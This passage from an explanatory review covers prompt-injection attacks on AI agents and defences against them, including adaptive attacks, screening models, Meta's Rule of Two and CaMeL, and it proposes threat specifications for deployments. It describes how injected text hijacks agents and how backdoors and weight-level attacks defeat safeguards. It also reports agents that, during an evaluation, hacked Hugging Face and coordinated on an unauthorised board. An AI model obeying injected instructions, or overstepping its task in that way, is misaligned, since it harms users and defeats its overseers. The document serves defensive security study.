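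The harm also depends on the agent's permissions. If the email assistant can only summarise messages, the worst result of a malicious email is a misleading summary. If it can also send messages, the same email may cause it to send the user's correspondence to the attacker. A threat model for an agent therefore has to list both the inputs an attacker can write to and the actions the agent can take after reading them.

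The threat model should also state what feedback the attacker gets. A spammer can't see what happens inside a stranger's inbox, but could probably open an account with the same product and test messages there until one works. Most of the evidence on defences concerns attackers who can test their attacks in advance.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, the paper on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks using emails and files that contain hostile text. But the original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods not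 adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that learn from each failure. In one version, a language model writes a piece of hostile text, then uses the defended system's response and the attempt's score to improve it. Another version also updates the attacking model's weights based on what works. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

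| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | RPO | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 96–100% |
| Screens text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
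| Screens text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that either defence almost solved the problem.

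MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this defence succeeded 76% of the time by searching repeatedly for an attack that worked. Full knowledge of the design raised the success rate by 19 points, to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

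These attackers worked under favourable conditions. When Nasr and colleagues tested the screening models, the attacker could see each screen's verdict and confidence score. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how hard it was to break. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary spammer would succeed. They acknowledge that screening models can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

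They also argue that people remain better attackers than machines. In a selected set of scenarios, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with one program, and a single contestant would presumably have succeeded in fewer scenarios than the whole group did.

### Replies and replications in 2026

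Another public contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), tested 13 models. Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

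The 0.5% success rate understates the risk because it is an average over all attempts, including the failures from which participants learned. An attacker who has found one working message can send it to thousands of people who use the same assistant. Attackers can also develop their attacks on a different model. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models worked on others 44–81% of the time, though attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

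By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in that contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Kurakin and colleagues also cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which adapted two well-known jailbreaking methods to agents, as evidence that automated, optimisation-based attacks work less well on larger, more recent models.

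Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health records. The user's task needs only one field, and the attacker wants the agent to make a specific call to a tool from the other. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams of two, search for text that triggers that call. They share notes, can see one another's best attempts, and may together test up to 320 candidates per scenario.

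The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model held out.

| Defending model | Attackers run on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attackers run on Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attackers run on Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly safe until the attackers used a model as strong as itself, so an evaluator who tested it only with the weaker attacker would have had no warning. Attackers did better still when they learned from one scenario to the next. Against agents running Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 34% of scenarios in the main test, where the attackers began every scenario with the same fixed list of strategies. It held out in only 5% when they started with an empty list and added whatever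 had worked.

The attacker's goals in this test were harmless, such as recording a false blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose them so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous action. They point out that several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. However, a model might well refuse some of the actions a real thief would want. They also switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models.

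A smaller test used AgentDojo's malicious goals and left those protections on. Attackers running on GLM-5.3, with 25 attempts each, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. In the main test, Argon's agents had succeeded against the same model in 97% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The attacker, the budget, the goals and the protections all changed between the two tests, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on model hardening alone.

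### Meta's Rule of Two

Other designs assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can cause. Meta's rule is the simplest. Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal the contents of the inbox only if the email assistant reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data, and can message new recipients without the user's approval. The developer can prevent the theft by removing any one of these conditions.

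Meta's rule assumes that an attacker can take complete control of the model through anything untrustworthy that it reads. Meta says that the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically", but only claims to prevent the worst consequences. A hijacked assistant could still give the user a false summary. The protection also depends on applying the labels correctly. A criminal may control a trusted friend's account, and Meta warns that users may approve a message without reading it.

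Meta does not measure how many tasks an agent fails to complete under the rule. The rule's main drawback is that it takes up people's attention, especially for work that runs in the background, where Meta admits that stopping to ask someone may be disruptive or ineffective.

### Separating the plan from the untrusted text

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent have all three properties but keeps untrusted text from determining its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program to carry out the request. It never sees the emails. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads them and returns, for example, a summary or a date. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from,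 and can check a security policy before each tool use.

If a user asks for the latest email to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague, Anna, the program has three steps: fetch the email, summarise it, and send Anna the summary. An instruction planted in the email can spoil the summary but cannot add a step that forwards the inbox, because the model that writes the steps never reads the instruction.

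Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan fixed in advance from trusted information, however persuasive the hostile text is and however many versions the attacker tries. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools are trustworthy.

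An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Suppose the user says, "Send the sales report to everyone who asked for it." The plan must send the report to anyone whose email requests it, so a stranger could get it by asking. A policy that lists who may read the report would stop this, but somebody has to write it. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule about the whole job, such as that every open security ticket must eventually be closed. Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before it runs, but it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

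Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop might be larger or smaller for a single email assistant than for these teams of agents. Some tasks are hard to plan in advance. If the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the right steps depend on text that the planner is not allowed to read.

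Progent, another defence that works outside the model, uses a language model to update its policies. Its developers attacked this update step and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Those rates cover only the attacks they thought of, whereas CaMeL's guarantee holds however an attack is worded.

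### When one agent is another agent's user

CaMeL assumes that the user's request can be trusted, but this assumption can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The summary included an instruction planted in the database, and the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as a trusted request and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

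The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no extra protection, so multi-CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it than these results.

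| Defence | Attacker assumed | Guarantee | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model, or special prompts | Uses attacks like those already known | None | Nasr and colleagues give no figure |
| Screening models | Does not adapt to the screen | None | No comparable figure, but false alarms block some harmless content |
| Rule of Two | Controls the model through any untrusted input | An unsupervised agent lacks one of the three things that the worst attacks need | Not measured; some tasks must wait for approval |
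| CaMeL | Writes untrusted content, but not the user's request | That content cannot add steps to the plan | 21.6 points on average; 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Multi-CaMeL | The same, in a system of several agents | The same, across all the agents | A further 3.2 points on average; 0.85 for the two strongest models |

The developer of the email assistant could reasonably use a screening model against mass-produced spam, which is cheap to send and often unoriginal. The developer needs the Rule of Two or something like CaMeL against an attacker who first tests attacks on their own account, at least for tasks that involve both private data and sending messages.

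### Attacks that no person directs

All these defences assume that a person wrote the hostile text, and the taxonomies make a similar assumption. RAND's tiers don't include misaligned models, and neither Zhang's attributes nor NIST's objectives obviously fit an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it evidence that highly capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". CaMeL would not cover such a case, because it relies on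 the privileged model to plan only what the user asked for.

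## Writing a threat specification for a deployment

A threat specification lists the adversary classes that a defence must withstand and those it need not. For the email assistant in the previous section, the list must include strangers who can write to the inbox, whereas a chatbot that reads only its user's prompts has no such attacker. Each of the four taxonomies provides part of what a deployer needs to write a specification.

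### The four taxonomies compared

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes what attackers do. RAND (2024) ranks attackers by how much they can commit to an operation, and Zhang describes who they are. Shankar and colleagues match attackers to depths of unlearning.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Dimensions | Are the classes ordered? | Does it name a sufficient defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
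| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks | System type, life-cycle stage, objective, capability, knowledge | Only knowledge, from black-box to white-box | No, it lists mitigations and their limits |
| RAND | Operations to steal weights | People, time, money, equipment and access, combined into one tier | Yes, from OC1 to OC5 | Yes, a security level for each tier |
| Zhang | People who might misuse a model | Six separate attributes | Within each attribute, but not across whole profiles | No, it guides the design of tests |
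| Shankar and colleagues | Threats from what a model has learned | Type of threat, entry point, access | Yes, for access and for depth of removal | Yes, a minimum depth for each threat |

Only two of the four taxonomies specify a sufficient defence, and the support for both is weak. RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, and no method reliably reaches the deepest level of unlearning. None of the four has a place for the test result that would show a defence had failed.

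A shared set of fields would also make specifications easier to compare. Zhang cites a study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the disagreement arose because the agencies rated different attributes. A common form could remove that kind of disagreement between AI evaluators, though they could still fill in the same field differently.

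### Why there may be no strongest attacker

Attackers have only a partial order. One attacker ranks at least as high as another if they can do everything the other can, but in many pairs each can do something the other can't. Such pairs can't be ranked, whereas numbers have a total order, so one of any two different numbers is always larger.

Suppose one person has planted documents in a chatbot's training data, and another has stolen a copy of the finished model. The poisoner can make the chatbot misbehave whenever a customer types a certain phrase, but cannot look inside it. The thief can read and edit the activations of the stolen copy, but cannot change the chatbot that customers use. The thief is the stronger attacker if the company is worried about secrets in the model, while the poisoner is stronger if the company is worried about what the chatbot does to customers.

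Shankar and colleagues treat the poisoner as having white-box power, even over a system that accepts only queries, because the poisoner knows the trigger. That explains why they demand true forgetting for backdoors, but the "white-box" label is misleading because a poisoner who can only type prompts cannot carry out any of the attacks on activations that broke RMU.

Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access required, from prompts to the training process, and expect attacks on training to come mostly from insiders or states. This is plausible for attacks that alter the training algorithm. But an outsider can poison public data by buying a few web domains, so an attack that ranks high on access may still cost little.

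Zhang's two example profiles cannot be ranked either. The radicalised researcher has more subject knowledge and patience than the criminal group, which has more technical skill, people, infrastructure and money. If two of Zhang's 12,500 profiles are drawn at random, the chance that the second is at least as high as the first on every attribute is

(15/25)^5 × (10/16) ≈ 4.9%

For an attribute with five tiers, 15 of the 25 possible pairs meet this condition, and for the one with four, 10 of 16 do. Counting both directions, just under 10% of pairs can be ranked. The share is probably higher among real attackers, since money buys people and equipment, but a deployer should still expect several attackers at the top of the list.

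The deployer should therefore cross an attacker off the list only if another attacker on it has all the same powers. This rule works only for testing safeguards, because a weaker attacker may gain more uplift from the model. Attackers can also acquire new powers. Vassilev and colleagues note that people often use queries to reconstruct a model so that they can then attempt attacks that require knowledge of its internals.

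### A form for the specification

The form below is a new synthesis of the four taxonomies and related work. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

| Field | What the deployer writes | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and harm | What needs protection, and what would count as harm | Objectives in Vassilev and colleagues |
| Access | The inputs, outputs, training data and weights the attacker can reach | Capabilities in Vassilev and colleagues |
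| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, the defence and the subject | Vassilev and colleagues; Zhang |
| Resources | Money, people, time, equipment and number of attempts | RAND; Zhang |
| Adaptivity | Whether the attacker knows the defence and can learn from failures | Shankar and colleagues |
| Exclusions | Attackers and harms outside the claim, and who deals with them | Scope of RAND's report |
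| Refuting test | The attack and the result that would prove the claim false | Added here |
| Revision | Events after which the specification no longer holds | Audits proposed by Zhang |

A deployment with several unranked attackers needs a separate entry for each. If the deployer is unsure about an attacker, Zhang allows a range of tiers, such as T1–T3 for anyone who will spend up to a month.

The access field has to cover the interface's settings as well as its main function. Verma and colleagues point out that some services let customers make chosen words more or less likely. An attacker can use this setting to work out the word probabilities, even if the host never meant to reveal them.

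The test field is for a refutation because passing a test proves little. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failed attempts, that limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts by the public.

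Zhang proposes that auditors return whenever a developer changes its description of attackers or releases a new model. Legal events can also be a reason for a new review. Shankar and colleagues mention Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, after which OpenAI gave users ways to have their data erased.

### Three specifications

The organisations, budgets and thresholds in these examples are invented. The hospital's assistant also reads letters from outside, so the hospital has three attackers: a nosy employee (A), a former contractor who kept a copy of the model (B), and a stranger who writes to the hospital (C).

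| Field | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable model | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset and harm | Novels; a user obtains long passages | Dangerous biology; a novice gets real help towards a weapon | Patient records; someone learns a fact they have no right to know |
| Access | Prompts and replies | Full access to the weights | A: prompts. B: the weights. C: letters that the assistant reads |
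| Knowledge | Has each book's opening and knows about the filter | Knows every defence, but has no training in biology | A: knows the patient. B: knows how the hospital trained the model. C: knows the product |
| Resources | 1,000 prompts in a month | $10,000 of computing and six months | A: a few prompts a day for a year. B: $10,000 of computing. C: 100 letters |
| Adaptivity | Rewrites prompts after each refusal | Unlimited private trials | A: sees every reply. B: unlimited private trials. C: tests letters on another copy of the product |
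| Exclusions | Stolen weights; imitation of an author's style | Trained biologists; state programmes | Staff entitled to open the record; break-ins to the records system |
| Refuting test | A tester obtains 50 consecutive words, or 1,000 words in total, from one novel | Novices with an altered copy clearly outperform those without it | A and C: a tester obtains a protected fact. B: a tester detects too many planted patients |
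| Revision | Fine-tuning or word probabilities become available; a new court ruling | A new attack appears, though only later releases can benefit | A new training run, a new tool or an erasure request |

### Defending the chatbot

Every reply passes through the host's servers, so the host can rely mainly on an output filter. The host could add behavioural suppression as a second layer if the model loses little general ability. Shankar and colleagues set behavioural suppression as the minimum depth for copyrighted text.

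A filter that blocks passages of 50 or more words also has to add up how much of each book an account has received. Otherwise, someone who asks for 40 words at a time could collect 40,000 words in 1,000 prompts, nearly half of a 90,000-word novel. The refuting test has to include a total for the same reason. The testers should know how the filter works and use the whole budget of prompts.

Several people could still pool what they get from separate accounts. The weights may also leak. RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. Neither the filter nor the suppression would offer much protection after a leak, so the company needs a separate plan for securing its weights.

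### Defending the downloadable model

Unlearning cannot reliably achieve the true forgetting that Shankar and colleagues require here, so the developer should filter the material out before training. The specification combines two adversaries, because someone with money and technical skill may alter the weights and a novice may then download the altered model.

The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models cost roughly $136 in computing. A budget of $10,000 would buy about 70 times as much computing, so the published results do not support this specification, and the developer would have to run a much larger attack. The developer could then give novices the altered model and harmless stand-in tasks, and compare their results with those of two other groups, one with only a search engine and one with the best existing open-weight model. The developer should decide beforehand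 how big a difference would block the release.

Trials of this kind can find large effects. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The figure cannot serve as an estimate for this release, because those models were not filtered open-weight ones and answering questions is easier than laboratory work. The trial does show that a comparison with ordinary searching is feasible.

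If the model fails at $10,000, the developer would do better to host it than to lower the budget in the specification until it passes. Lowering the budget would achieve nothing, since nobody can stop a downloader from spending more. Even a model that passes could help people who supply the missing papers themselves, and the excluded biologists could still download it.

### Defending the hospital assistant

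The hospital should first ask whether the records need to be in the weights. The assistant could look up a record when an employee needs it, under the hospital's existing permissions. The contractor's copy would then contain no patient records. However, the stranger's letters would become more dangerous, because the assistant could access live records while reading them.

If the hospital must fine-tune on records, it has to protect them before it trains. For memorised personal data, the survey's table recommends representation-level attenuation, and Shankar and colleagues consider influence-based unlearning the most suitable family. But unlearning a record later does not change a copy of the model that the contractor already has. Differentially private training, with all of a patient's records treated as one unit, limits what that copy can reveal. Defending against the employee and the stranger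 requires other measures, such as checking each reply against the employee's permissions and preventing the assistant from sending messages out after it has read a letter.

To test the training, the hospital could invent 1,000 patients, toss a coin for each, and add only the "heads" to the training data. An auditor with the weights then guesses how each coin fell. If the hospital claims ε = 1 and δ = 0, the auditor's expected share of correct guesses can be at most

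e^ε / (1 + e^ε) ≈ 73.1%

If the claim is true, the auditor would therefore get 775 or more right in only about one in a thousand audits, so such a score would be strong evidence against the claim. A single training run can be enough, since Vassilev and colleagues cite a method by Steinke and colleagues that audits many planted records at once. Some of the invented patients should have rare diagnoses, so that the audit covers the records most at risk.

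The real patients still face more risk than "differentially private" might suggest. The guarantee allows an attacker to be right 73% of the time on a question where guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is a good deal of leakage, although most attacks probably achieve less. A smaller ε would lower the risk but also reduce accuracy somewhat. The audit doesn't cover the employee or the stranger, so the hospital needs separate tests for them.

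### Defences fitted to the specification

A specification could encourage a developer to build a defence that does little beyond passing the stated test, but attackers have no reason to stay within the specification. Schwinn and colleagues warn that the narrower a defence's threat model, the more likely the defence is to break when someone loosens the constraints, and they recommend keeping those constraints as loose as possible.

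An experiment by Schwinn and colleagues shows how much one constraint on the attacker can matter. Most tests at the time let the attacker change only text. The researchers instead changed the embeddings inside Llama-2-7b-chat, and the model began to comply with every harmful request in their test set, after an average of 8.8 optimisation steps. They report that this was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks then available.

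Removing every constraint would make the test less useful, though. If the attacker has full access to the weights and ample resources, nearly every defence fails, so the host of a chat service would learn little about which to buy. Schwinn and colleagues themselves support simple, narrow benchmarks for comparing methods while attacks are still inefficient. They suggest using the gap between results on old and new benchmarks to gauge how far defences have been fitted to the old ones.

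Deployers can apply the same idea by also testing against an attacker one class above the stated one. Attackers have no single ranking, so this means loosening one field of the specification at a time.

| Deployment | Stated attacker | One class above |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts, or access to word probabilities |
| Downloadable model | No training in biology | A trained biologist joins |
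| Hospital assistant | The contractor has one version of the model | The contractor has the versions from before and after a deletion |

The extra test shows whether a defence weakens gradually or collapses. The hardened version of QwQ, for example, would have passed a relearning test with ten training pairs and failed badly with 25.

A defence that fails when a limit on the attacker is lifted is most worrying if the deployer only assumes that limit and cannot enforce it. The host of a chatbot can prevent users from fine-tuning the model, so a defence that would fail against fine-tuning may be acceptable there. But the host cannot limit users' patience, skill or knowledge of the defence. A specification can reasonably rely on limits the deployer controls, but should otherwise assume that attackers are highly capable.

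This answers much, but not all, of the objection. An attacker two classes above could still succeed, and a developer that knows both tests can fit the defence to both. An outside tester could make this harder by waiting until the developer has finished the defence before choosing which field to loosen.

### When the developer and the deployer differ

Another company probably trained the model and the hospital adapted it, so neither organisation can fill in the whole form alone. Vassilev and colleagues observe that how the developer releases the model affects whether attackers can control its weights, and that the application built on it can expose new data.

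The developer should write a specification for the model, and the deployer should write one for the finished application. Each should fill in the fields it controls or knows most about. The developer knows where the training data came from and which attacks it has tested. This knowledge is especially important for backdoors, which the hospital is unlikely to find by trying prompts. The hospital knows which employees can use the assistant and which letters the assistant reads.

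The deployer should base the final launch decision on its own specification. Verma and colleagues argue that testers have to attack the complete application, including its search tools and filters, since a test of the model alone misses weaknesses in the other parts. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards, so the hospital cannot simply reuse the developer's test results after its own training run.

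Either organisation might use the exclusions to pass a difficult attacker to the other. A developer could exclude anyone who fine-tunes the model, while the hospital assumes the developer has dealt with them. The contract should therefore assign each excluded attacker to somebody. A developer that publishes weights has no contract with most of the people who download them, so a hospital that uses such a model has to take responsibility for every excluded attacker itself.
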